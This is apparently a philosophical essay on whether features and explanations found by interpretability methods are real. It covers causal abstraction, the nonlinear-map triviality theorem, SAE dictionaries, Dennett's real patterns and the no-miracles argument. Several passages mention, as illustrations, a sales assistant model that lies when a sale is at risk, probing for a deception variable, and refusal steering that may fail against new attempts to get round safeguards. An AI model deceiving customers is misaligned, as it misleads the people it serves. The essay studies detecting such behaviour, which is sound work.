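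In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell more directly, arguing that Newman has not shown structural knowledge to be uninformative and that it may be the most we can hope for. A standard example, which Frigg and Votsis discuss, shows how much we can learn from the list of things a term applies to. If we have a list of exactly the animals with hearts, we cannot tell whether the property they share is having a heart or having a kidney, because the same animals have both. But we can rule out having a pharynx, since flatworms have a pharynx and no heart. This helps only if we can check which animals are on the list, whereas Newman was criticizing knowledge that some list exists.

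### Swapping a value between two runs

Experimenters can test causal relations in a neural network directly, which might seem to remove Newman's problem. Causal abstraction is the standard formal account of when a network carries out an algorithm. Under this account, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part must affect the output just as changing the variable would.

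Suppose a network reads four letters and answers "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this task computes *L*, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, then computes *R* in the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" when *L* = *R*. Researchers test whether the network works like this with interchange interventions:

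1. They choose a base input, such as AABC. Here *L* = 1 and *R* = 0, so the answer is "no".
2. They choose a source input, such as DEFF. Here *L* = 0 and *R* = 1, so the answer is again "no".
3. They run the algorithm on the base input but replace *L* with its value from the source. Now *L* and *R* are both 0, so the algorithm predicts "yes".
4. They run the network on the source input and record the part of the activation that they think holds *L*. They then run the network on the base input, overwrite the same part with the recorded value, and let the later layers finish.
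5. They check whether the network answers "yes".

The proportion of such tests in which the network matches the algorithm is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Step 4 depends on knowing where *L* is. Suppose one layer has two neurons, holding *L* + *R* and *L* − *R*. The base input gives (1, 1) and the source gives (1, −1). Replacing the base's first neuron with the source's changes nothing. Replacing the second gives (1, −1), which changes both variables at once and leaves the answer at "no". Neither neuron passes the test, but half their sum is *L* and half their difference is *R*. As (*L*, *R*), the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Overwriting the base's *L* with the source's gives (0, 0). Both neurons are then 0, and the network answers "yes".

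The conversion from neurons to new coordinates is called an alignment map. Researchers usually train one to maximize interchange intervention accuracy, and they usually consider only linear maps, like the one in this example. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

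- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in every layer.
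- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, if experimenters transplant only values that arise from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice. For example, they prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore computer rounding.

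The proof works because the activation identifies the input. An alignment map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and store the result in a separate coordinate. When an experimenter transplants that coordinate from another run, the result is usually a combination that no real input produces. The map can convert this combination back into any unused activation, including one that leads the later layers to the answer the algorithm predicts, so it passes the test by doing the algorithm's computation itself.

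The parallel with Newman is close. If any reversible map is allowed, the claim that a network carries out an algorithm requires only that the network gives the right answers, keeps track of its inputs and has enough neurons. Demopoulos and Friedman reached much the same conditions for the truth of a theory, which required only that the theory be right about what we observe and that the world contain enough things. The theorem also gives Yudell some support. Interchange interventions already test causal claims about what would happen if a value were different, but the result is still trivial when someone can choose contrived variables to make those claims true.

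The theorem does not apply if we allow only linear maps, so it does not undermine the earlier steering experiments. In those experiments, researchers added or removed a fixed direction, which is a linear operation.

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps to see whether such contrived solutions turn up in practice. On a version of the matching task that used short lists of numbers instead of letters, linear maps were much less accurate in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. These results alone might suggest that the network computes *L* and *R* early and then merges them. But nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers, so *L* and *R* no longer appeared to be confined to the early layers. The most complex maps even scored above 80 per cent on networks with random weights. However, for an algorithm that simply stores the first item, every kind of map stayed at around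 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think that a suitable map can exist but be hard to find, and that theirs were too small.

They also tested the Pythia language models on a task about names. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training. Yet nonlinear maps achieved perfect accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The theorem does not cover these random models, because they don't solve the task, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

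Accuracy was low when the test used names that had not appeared in the map's training data, so the map had apparently learned facts about particular names. As the largest model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map therefore seems to track something the model learns. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

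### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the maps removes the triviality, but several explanations may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for explanations of networks so small that they could check nearly every possibility. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They described its workings with logic gates assigned to the network's own neurons, so the explanations could not depend on an elaborate map.

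They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. They found 159 such placements in all, with at least one for each algorithm.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network has two inputs. One neuron holds the number of inputs that are on, another holds the number that are off, and the network outputs 1 when both numbers are 1. We could read the neurons as "at least one input is on" and "at least one input is off", with the network outputting 1 when both are true. Or we could read them as "both inputs are on" and "both inputs are off", with the network outputting 1 when neither is true. Each reading correctly describes the network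 for every combination of inputs.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring simple explanations did not narrow them to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than another.

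These numbers overstate the disagreement a little. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same value in several places. In the invented case, the network holds two counts, which both readings describe roughly and which a search limited to logic gates could not find. Still, nobody knows the equivalent of the two counts for a large language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to large models, but ask why we should expect the problem to go away. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

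Someone who wants only prediction and control may not mind having many explanations, but a realist should, because at most some of them describe what the network does.

### Claiming only what the interventions can identify

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers should claim no more than their experiments can identify. Hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and the evidence can support the class but not any particular member. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, so an observer without a magnet can say only that each filing is one or the other.

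The two readings of the XOR neurons form such a class until someone intervenes. Suppose one input is on, so both neurons hold 1, and an experimenter replaces the first neuron's value with a 2 taken from a run with both inputs on. On the first reading, "at least one is on" was already true, so the output should stay at 1. On the second reading, "both are on" has become true, so the output should fall to 0. Either result would count against one of the readings.

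Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to refusal. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, researchers can claim that the intervention worked under the conditions they tested, but not that it will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes", which the papers may have used loosely.

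How much researchers need to identify depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. In reply to pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by success on measurable tasks, they argue that such success is a guide to performance elsewhere only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail at the real goal.

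They describe their view as close to structural realism, because it concerns which structure researchers can recover rather than which entities exist. But the view still faces the problem of unlimited maps. If researchers allow any reversible map, the equivalence class for a network that solves a task includes every algorithm for that task, and no interchange intervention can narrow it. Researchers have to limit the candidates before their experiments can identify anything.

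### Does the limit have to be believed?

A researcher might say that a trained Pythia model has a variable that records who the giver is, but that she has no opinion about how networks store variables. If she allows any map, her claim is also true of a model with random weights. So she allows only linear maps, and one of them passes her tests. Has she now taken a side on how networks store variables?

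There is a good argument that she has. If she chose linear maps because she thinks networks store variables as directions, she is relying on the linear representation hypothesis. If she had no reason for the choice, it is unclear why a linear map's success should be evidence about the network when a nonlinear map's success is not. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to believe the features they are looking for are linear, so the choice depends on a belief about encoding.

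She could answer that the limit is only a rule of method, which she can follow without believing that all features are linear, or even that most are. Someone who finds a coin with a metal detector does not have to believe that everything underground is metal. The rule is meant to keep the map from computing the result itself, and she can check whether it succeeds. If the map works on names that were not used to fit it, and an equally flexible map fails on a copy of the model with random weights, the first map is unlikely to have produced the result by itself.

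This answer works when she finds a variable, but not when she fails to find one. If she can't find a variable for deception with a linear map, she can't conclude that the model lacks one unless she believes that such a variable would be linear. Linearity is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a linear map can still fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. A rotation of the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama 3.1-8B's activations has more than eight million adjustable angles, and even picking out a single direction takes 4,095.

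Even for discoveries, the rule depends on some belief. Her checks show that the information is much easier to extract from the trained model than from the random one. To conclude that the model *uses* the variable, she must also assume that a network stores the variables it uses in a form that later layers can act on without much further processing. This assumption is about how networks store information, so it is part of the encoding theory, but a modest part. It could be true whether variables are stored as directions, rings or other curves, and whether or not superposition is true.

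It is also easy to defend. The next layer of a network can perform only a limited calculation, so it cannot act on a variable that takes a separate eight-layer network to extract. Several layers together can do more, so the limit is vague, but a lookup table covering every possible input is well beyond it. She has to give up complete neutrality about encoding, just as Russell's defenders had to claim some knowledge of relations beyond their structure.

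She could drop even this modest assumption and treat her rule as her definition of "variable". Another researcher could then choose a different rule and get a different list, and nothing in the network would make either of them wrong. Carnap would have been comfortable with that, and both researchers could still steer models successfully. But "the model has a variable for the giver" would then mean only that the model meets her definition, which would give her no reason to believe that the variable is one of the model's own working parts.

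## Can predictive usefulness make a pattern real?

A researcher who counts anything that passes her own tests as a variable can find variables without learning what the network's working parts are. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a standard that depends less on the researcher but does not require a pattern to be a separate part of anything. On this view, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of them.

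### Dennett's mild realism

Dennett was writing about beliefs. If you throw a brick at someone, anyone can predict that they will duck, because they will believe the brick is about to hit them. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. Philosophers disagreed about what the success of belief-based predictions shows. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, like sentences in an inner language. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better.

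Dennett's own position, which he calls mild realism, is that beliefs are like centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, even though it is not one of the chair's parts. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but it is no use to any science.

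To make the idea precise, Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots. The same program produced all six by printing alternating black and white bars and then adding different amounts of random noise. Any frame can be described by listing its dots, which takes 900 bits and is called the bit map. For a frame with little noise, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett says a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that describing the bars saves no space. Dennett is reluctant to say that this frame contains the bar pattern, even though the program began by printing it.

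### Counting the bits

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits consists of one 10-bit pattern repeated 100 times, except that noise has flipped a share *p* of the bits at random. We can send someone the whole string, which takes 1,000 bits, or we can send the pattern once and then say which bits were flipped. The second method takes about

10 + 1000 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

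*H* is the binary entropy, the average number of bits needed to record whether a bit was flipped. The formula ignores the few bits needed to encode "repeat 100 times". With 1 per cent noise, the description takes 91 bits. With 10 per cent it takes 479, and with 50 per cent it takes 1,010, slightly more than the raw list. The description becomes as long as the raw list at about 44 per cent noise.

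At 10 per cent noise, someone who bets on the next bit by following the pattern will win 90 per cent of the time. Dennett imagines two such gamblers, Jones and Brown. Suppose Jones uses the pattern and accepts the errors, while Brown notices that all the errors fall in every second repetition, where the error rate is 20 per cent. Brown's description takes only about 371 bits. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is only an appearance, but Jones can reply that it is easier to use and still makes money. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. He also thinks that two people could predict someone's behaviour equally well over the long run by attributing different beliefs to her, and that no deeper fact would show which beliefs she really had.

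### Ladyman and Ross's criterion

Ladyman and Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, quote the definition from the 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. With its second clause divided in two, it holds that a pattern *P* is real if and only if:

1. *P* is projectible.
2. *P* has a model that carries information about at least one pattern *D*, and the encoding used has less logical depth than the bit-map encoding of *D*.
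3. No physically possible device could project *D* by computing information about some other real pattern whose logical depth is lower than *P*'s.

A pattern is projectible if it lets us calculate cases we have not observed. A rule for calculating eclipses is projectible, unlike a table of past ones. Logical depth is the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from the shortest program for it. So the information condition roughly means that knowing *P* must save some of the work of producing *D* from scratch. The last condition is meant to exclude redundant patterns, so that we believe only in those needed for a complete description of the world. It mentions physically possible devices because, as Ladyman explains, the people who use a theory are part of the universe and need a way to get information about the rest of it.

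Suñé and Martínez show that the definition does not exclude all redundant patterns. They restate it in terms of program length, the more usual measure, and imagine a dataset made of three random strings of 200 megabytes each, followed by an exact copy of all three. The first string is a real pattern, because it occurs twice and knowing it saves 200 megabytes. But the string would still count as real with 200 megabytes of meaningless noise added to the end, because the padded string is still informative about the dataset, and nothing shorter than its 400 megabytes could reproduce the whole dataset, which takes 600.

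They propose to discard a pattern if a simpler one gives all the same information about the data. But, as they acknowledge, anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset, so the data have to come from the world.

### Fluids and phonons

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea to physics, using the example of a sealed box of water. One theory describes about 10²⁴ molecules, with six numbers for the position and velocity of each. Another describes a continuous fluid with a density, pressure and temperature at every point. The molecular theory contains no fluid. If that made the fluid only a useful fiction, molecules would be fictions too, because they depend on electrons and nuclei, which depend on quantum fields. Even the best current theory of those fields is an approximation to something unknown.

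Wallace instead adopts what he calls Dennett's Criterion. A large-scale object is a pattern in smaller things, and it is real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting reliably. The fluid meets this standard, and so do phonons, the quasi-particles that physicists use to describe vibrations in a crystal, which are patterns in the movements of its atoms. Gelfert argued that quasi-particles are not extra ingredients of a solid. Wallace can agree, because on his view an object need not be an ingredient. For example, a wave moves across a pond while the water mostly stays where it is, so the wave is not made of water in the way a wall is made of bricks.

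Besides usefulness, Wallace points to a fact that does not depend on anyone's purposes. Physicists can derive the equations of fluids, approximately and under certain assumptions, from the equations for molecules, so they can calculate how a few large-scale quantities change without having to follow the individual molecules. Whether such a calculation is possible is a mathematical question, and only the choice of words for describing it is partly practical.

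Wallace hesitates to extend his account beyond physics, but it suggests a demanding test for features. If features were like a fluid's density and pressure, one could calculate a network's later features and output from its earlier features alone, ignoring whatever the dictionary left out. Existing dictionaries fall well short of this, since GPT-4 predicted text much worse when researchers replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstructions.

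### Does a dictionary shorten the description?

Dennett's own test is easier to pass, as we can see from a rough calculation using the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. Each activation was a list of 768 numbers, which takes 6,144 bits at eight bits per number. An SAE described it with 64 entries out of 16,384. Identifying those entries takes about 600 bits, and recording their amounts at the same precision takes another 512. The total is about 1,112 bits, less than a fifth of the raw list. The dictionary itself adds almost nothing when its bits are spread over a billion tokens.

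However, the shorter description leaves out about 11 per cent of the variance, which an exact copy would have to include. If the activations and the remainder both resemble Gaussian noise spread evenly over the dimensions, having the reconstruction saves about 1.6 bits on each of the 768 numbers, or about 1,230 bits in total. That is only slightly more than the 1,112 bits needed for the reconstruction itself. So the dictionary easily passes as an approximate description of the activations, but might barely pass as an exact one.

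Approximation is normal in science. Ladyman notes that the gas laws use three quantities in place of something like 10²³, and that nobody could recover the exact state of the gas from those three. But how much error we choose to accept affects which dictionary gives the shortest description. Doubling the number of entries adds about one bit for each active entry, or 64 bits per activation here. The larger dictionary is worthwhile only if we care about the extra detail it captures.

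Entries like "yellow" that merely reflect the inputs also pass the test. Suppose that red and green appear together in half of 1,000 activations and never appear separately. Recording each colour on its own takes 2,000 bits, but recording whether yellow is present takes 1,000, so yellow is a real pattern in the activations. The interpretable entries that Heap and colleagues found in networks with random weights could pass in the same way, because text has plenty of structure before any network learns from it.

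To support the claim that a network *uses* a feature, the data must include what the network does next and what it does when an experimenter changes the feature. Dennett says that finding a predictive pattern of this kind also means finding a causal power, which experimenters can test by varying the pattern. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Ladyman adds that scientists normally expect a real object to show up in several kinds of data, whereas the moving shapes in the Game of Life, Dennett's favourite computer simulation, show up in only one. A direction meets this higher standard if it shortens the description of the activations, predicts the output and has the expected effect when removed.

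### Does the label work on new text?

A feature's label is also a short description of the texts on which the feature is active. It is projectible only if it also fits texts that nobody used to choose it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested something close to this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each SAE entry, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The entry's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. They left out labels because a vague label would have made a good entry look unreliable. Their test therefore measures how well even an accurate label could predict when the entry is active.

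They sampled 10,000 entries from a dictionary of about a million for the language model Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 were suitable for testing. Most had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 entries that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 for dictionaries of a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs they compared.

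To check whether the new passages were simply poor imitations, human judges looked at 62 that had failed to activate easily interpretable entries, without knowing which passages had failed. They rated 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated the entry. Most of the failures were therefore due to the entries rather than the passages. The results cover only fairly common and simple features, because Tian and colleagues excluded entries that were rarely active or that stopped activating when a passage was shortened. This removed 79 per cent of the entries in the million-entry dictionaries.

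There can be a pattern even when a feature's sensitivity is low. Suppose 100 passages out of 1,000 are about coffee, and a feature is active on 90 of them and nowhere else. Listing where it is active takes about 437 bits, but only 47 if we already know which passages are about coffee. If the feature is active on just 20 of the coffee passages, the list takes 141 bits without that knowledge and 72 with it. Knowing the topic still cuts the length by about half, but which coffee passages activate the feature either depends on something else or is noise.

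Sometimes we know why a dictionary entry fails. A general entry for mathematics may stay inactive whenever a more specific one, such as algebra, is active, just as an entry for women's names may exclude "Lily". The general entry's failures then follow a rule, like the errors that Brown learned to predict. "Mathematics not covered by a more specific entry" better describes when the entry is active, but this pattern depends on the rest of the dictionary, and we may learn little about the network from it.

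Sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms. The entry that Ronge and colleagues found for both coffee and coffins could get a perfect sensitivity score by responding to every new passage about coffee, even if it also responded to passages about coffins.

### Chang and what people can do

In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), the philosopher Hasok Chang bases his account of what is real on activities rather than data. He calls an activity coherent if people's actions in it fit together in a way that makes sense for achieving their aim. Someone lighting a candle, for example, strikes a match, shields it from the wind and holds it to the wick. Chang holds that something is real to the degree that people can carry out coherent activities by relying on it and its properties. He accepts that we pick things out with our own concepts, but not that we can decide whether an activity that relies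 on those things will work.

The company that reduced its sales assistant's lies by subtracting a direction might also be able to use that direction to raise alarms and to find lies in old conversations, including in languages it has not tested. More activities would then rely on the supposed deception feature, which would give the feature a better claim to be real. But if subtracting almost any vector would have reduced the lies by making the model terse, the company's success did not rely on a deception feature, so under Chang's standard it does not support the feature's claim to be real.

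Hacking's argument about electrons also started from what experimenters can do, but he took their success as evidence of a further fact, that electrons exist. Chang holds that to be real is to be something coherent activities can rely on. Dennett's position is similar, with compression and prediction in place of activities. Practical success therefore counts more directly towards realism on these two views than on the others. An entity realist has to consider whether the experiment might have worked even if the entity didn't exist. Chang or Dennett would ask only whether the success depended on the supposed feature and whether it will continue in new cases. The £52,000 the company saves in refunds still has no bearing on the matter.

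### Too many real things

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that we cannot separate real patterns from unreal ones, so if any are real, all of them are. One can write any data set as the sum of any pattern and a remainder, and scientists regularly find several patterns in the same data. For example, the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's gravity is uneven, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Someone interested in any one of these differences treats the others as noise.

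Any pattern can be subtracted from any data, but not every pattern makes the description shorter. Even so, compression alone is a weak filter. In the earlier example with 10 per cent noise, 772 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit patterns shorten the description of the string, and the other 252, which have exactly five wrong digits, save nothing. A pattern with one wrong digit reduces the description to about 690 bits, and one with four wrong digits still saves about nine bits.

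Removing the rest requires a rule against redundancy, because anyone who has the best pattern learns nothing more about the string from the others. (Suñé and Martínez's version would need a tie-breaker, since it discards only the more complex of two overlapping patterns.) Such a rule would keep all three patterns in the height of the sea, because each adds information that the others lack, but it might not keep all five entries about coffee that Ronge and colleagues found in one layer. McAllister could reply that the world produces every part of the data, including what we call noise. But if "real" means only "produced by the world", every SAE entry is real, and calling an entry real doesn't help a researcher decide whether to trust it.

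Chang's view is at least as generous. Chemists who believed in phlogiston smelted ores and classified reactions coherently, and Chang has argued elsewhere that they gave up on it too soon. By this standard, phlogiston seems to have been partly real. A reader who finds that absurd has reason to prefer a stricter test, such as requiring that no other account support the same activities better.

### Useful to us, or compressible whoever looks?

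The length of a dataset's shortest description does not depend on what anyone wants, whereas usefulness does. That length varies with the language used, but only by a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual, which hardly matters for a large dataset. A random 1,000-digit code that opens a safe is useful to a thief but contains no pattern, and a regularity in Neptune's weather would be real even if nobody ever had a use for it.

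People's interests affect which data they describe, how much error they tolerate and how much calculation they can do. Dennett says that it is up to the observer to choose between two equally real patterns on practical grounds. But once the observer has chosen, the world determines whether the pattern works. Ladyman gives Maxwell's example of treating a body as a point when its size does not matter for the purpose at hand. We can treat a planet this way for some purposes, but classical mechanics does not work for electrons, whatever our purpose.

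Suppose two sets of directions describe an evenly filled region of activation space equally well. They are like Jones's and Brown's patterns would be if neither pattern had any advantage over the other. Dennett would count both sets as real, unless data about the later layers gave one an advantage.

Interests play a larger role in Chang's account, because an activity is coherent only in relation to an aim, so there would be no coherent activities if nobody had any aims. Chang can say that it would still be possible for people to rely on things. But this brings the view closer to Dennett's, since it bases reality on regularities that exist whether or not anyone uses them.

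### Is this instrumentalism under another name?

Wallace raises this worry about his own criterion. A physicist who calls phonons real and another who uses them without calling them real will do the same physics. Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of instrumentalism or a kind of realism. Ladyman and Ross accept both labels. In passages that Suñé and Martínez quote, they endorse "instrumentalism about all propositions referring to self-subsistent individual objects" and "realism about the domain of scientific description".

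The view differs from the older instrumentalism because it treats claims about patterns as literally true or false. For Dennett, "this entry marks a pattern of coffee-related text" is false if the label doesn't help predict when the entry is active on new text, even if researchers find the label convenient. He makes the same point about astrology. Its followers see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has become rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others".

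Dennett's view differs less from van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. If we count activations and outputs as observable, a constructive empiricist can believe that a direction shortens the description of the activations, that its label works on new text and that removing it has the predicted effect. She can still suspend judgement on whether the feature exists. Dennett would say that she has nothing left to suspend judgement about, because a pattern's existence consists in facts like these. They disagree about what it takes for a feature to exist, even though they agree about what the network will do in every case.

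Realism about features is therefore easier to reach by this route, partly because a real pattern, unlike a feature in the strict sense, need not stand for anything or be used by the network. The sales assistant's habit of lying when a sale is at risk could be a real pattern in its conversations even if no single direction was responsible for it. A coffee direction in a network with random weights can be a real pattern in the activations, even though nothing the network writes is about coffee. Anyone who calls a feature real in Dennett's sense should say whether it is a pattern in the activations, in the text that activates it or in what the network does.

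## Does a model's success show that its picture of the world is true?

A pattern can be real in a network's activations even if nothing outside the network corresponds to it. The imaginary network that forecast the position of Mars may have computed with an epicycle, although planets do not move on epicycles. But its forecasts were good, and realists usually take good forecasts as a sign that a theory is roughly true. If they are right about theories, perhaps they should also take good forecasts as a sign that a network's picture of the world is roughly true. Networks now predict the weather and the shapes of proteins with great accuracy.

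### The no-miracles argument, applied twice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their realism about features on the no-miracles argument. They take it to support the claims that our best theories are approximately true and that the things these theories describe, such as electrons, exist. They then apply the argument to trained networks. Like a theory, a network condenses a large body of data and predicts new cases, and networks do this very well for images, text, computer code and Go. They argue that this success would be miraculous if the networks' representations and computations did not at least roughly match the things and laws behind the training data. They conclude that the representations correspond to things in the world, and that the theory implicit in a network is a useful guide to the truth about its subject.

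Ayonrinde and Jaburi's second application concerns a researcher's explanation of the network. They use "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of how a network produces its outputs in terms of its learned internal structures. Researchers can't compare a proposed explanation with the ur-explanation directly. But if the proposed explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it would be another miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. Their best example is an account of a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. They acknowledge that other explanations do less well, and that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak.

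They conclude from the two arguments that we should be realists about features and that a network has only one ur-explanation. But the first argument supports a belief about the network's picture of the world, while the second supports a belief about which variables the network computes with. The second could succeed even if the first failed, as it might for the Mars network.

The claim that there is only one ur-explanation is harder to defend, because Méloux and colleagues found thousands of consistent explanations for one tiny network. When so many explanations pass the tests, it isn't miraculous for a wrong one to pass.

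### Accuracy without a theory

Networks differ from theories in ways that might block the first argument. An earlier version of the argument, which the same philosophers revised in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), addressed three of these differences. First, a network's weights are not sentences, so they cannot be true, but a map is not a sentence either and can still be accurate. Second, nobody intends an activation to stand for anything, but the leading naturalistic theories of mind explain how brain states can represent things without anyone intending them to. Third, nobody can point to a part of the network that is the theory.

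The reply to this last point is that scientific predictions rarely come from a theory alone. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred the existence of another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers then found it and named it Neptune. He used Newton's laws, but also observations, approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets. His successful prediction came from all of these together, and the argument for AI likewise concerns a network's representations as a whole.

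The main example was AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In the field's main competition in 2020, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom, while the next best system's was 2.8. It is hard to see how AlphaFold 2 could have done this if it systematically misrepresented the geometry of proteins. But the conclusion was only that the argument works as well for AI as for scientific theories. An anti-realist could accept this and say that the argument fails in both cases.

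In the 2026 version, the philosophers make a weaker claim, that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. They illustrate this with GraphCast, a weather-forecasting system, and say that even anti-realists can accept the new argument. This makes the argument more plausible, but it also gives a scientist less reason to believe what a network's internal states seem to indicate about the weather.

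Le Verrier's case also shows why the success of a whole network is weak evidence about any one feature. His prediction of Neptune drew on the Titius–Bode law, which suggested that the planet would be about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. Neptune is only about 1.6 times as far, so the prediction succeeded even though one component was badly wrong.

### Prediction without an ontology

Hooker and Hooker (2017) argue in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* that the success of machine learning is a problem for realists. A network produces what they call naked predictions, numbers without any account of what exists. If science needs only such predictions, it gives us no guidance about ontology, and they call this position anti-realist by default.

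Hooker and Hooker look for something that only an interpretable theory can provide. One candidate is knowledge of what is possible and what is necessary. Newton's theory covers how planets would move in solar systems that don't exist, whereas a learning algorithm has only the correlations in its data. But someone interested only in prediction can reply that this knowledge is a convenience, since all that matters is getting the right output for each input. They find a possible exception in systems that change their behaviour abruptly after an extremely small change in conditions, which a computer with limited precision may not capture, but they don't regard the point as settled.

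They also imagine a Newton who had machine learning but could not work out the law of gravitation. By comparing the network's internal states for different planets and moons, he might find hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that the network could use but he could not. A Martian might find the same pages easy to work with. Realists would then have to say whether the theories we call interpretable describe the world especially well or merely suit human minds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the similar possibility of "alien concepts", which a network depends on but no human could ever understand. They conjecture that few important concepts are like this, and leave the arguments to future work.

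Hooker and Hooker nevertheless remain realists, because they think that understanding what exists is valuable in itself. That is a reason to want a true theory, but it is not evidence that a successful network contains one. They also assumed that the layers between input and output generally have no meaning anyone could state. Researchers have since found many internal quantities that they can interpret and change, so some of a network's predictions can be explained better than they could in 2017. But a model can still predict well without a true picture of the world, and the no-miracles argument depends on how often that happens.

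### How often do false models succeed?

Suppose that models with a true picture of the world always succeed and models with a false one succeed 10 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of models have a true picture, then in a group of 1,000, all 10 models with a true picture succeed, and so do 99 of the 990 with a false one. A successful model then has a 10 in 109 chance of having a true picture, or about 9 per cent. If half of the models have a true picture, 500 models with a true picture and 50 with a false one succeed, and the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

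A false model would be unlikely to succeed in either case, but success makes truth likely only in the second. Inferring that a successful model is probably true because a false one would probably fail ignores the base rate, which is the share of true models in the whole group.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a reply from the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, who estimate the base rate from the share of models that succeed. If *r* is the share that succeeds and *b* is the share that is true, then on the same assumptions

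*r* = *b* + 0.1(1 − *b*), so *b* = (*r* − 0.1) / 0.9

If 30 per cent of models succeed, the base rate of true models is 22 per cent, and a successful model has a 74 per cent chance of being true. This is an improvement, because we can count successes without first deciding which models are true. But the result is very sensitive to the assumption that false models succeed 10 per cent of the time. If they succeed 25 per cent of the time, the same 30 per cent overall success rate implies a base rate of about 7 per cent, and a successful model has only a 22 per cent chance of being true.

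Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that this criticism treats theories as random draws from a population, which is not how scientists arrive at them. Networks are not random draws either, because training selects them for good predictions. But if a false picture predicts as well as the true one and is easier to reach, training will tend to find the false one.

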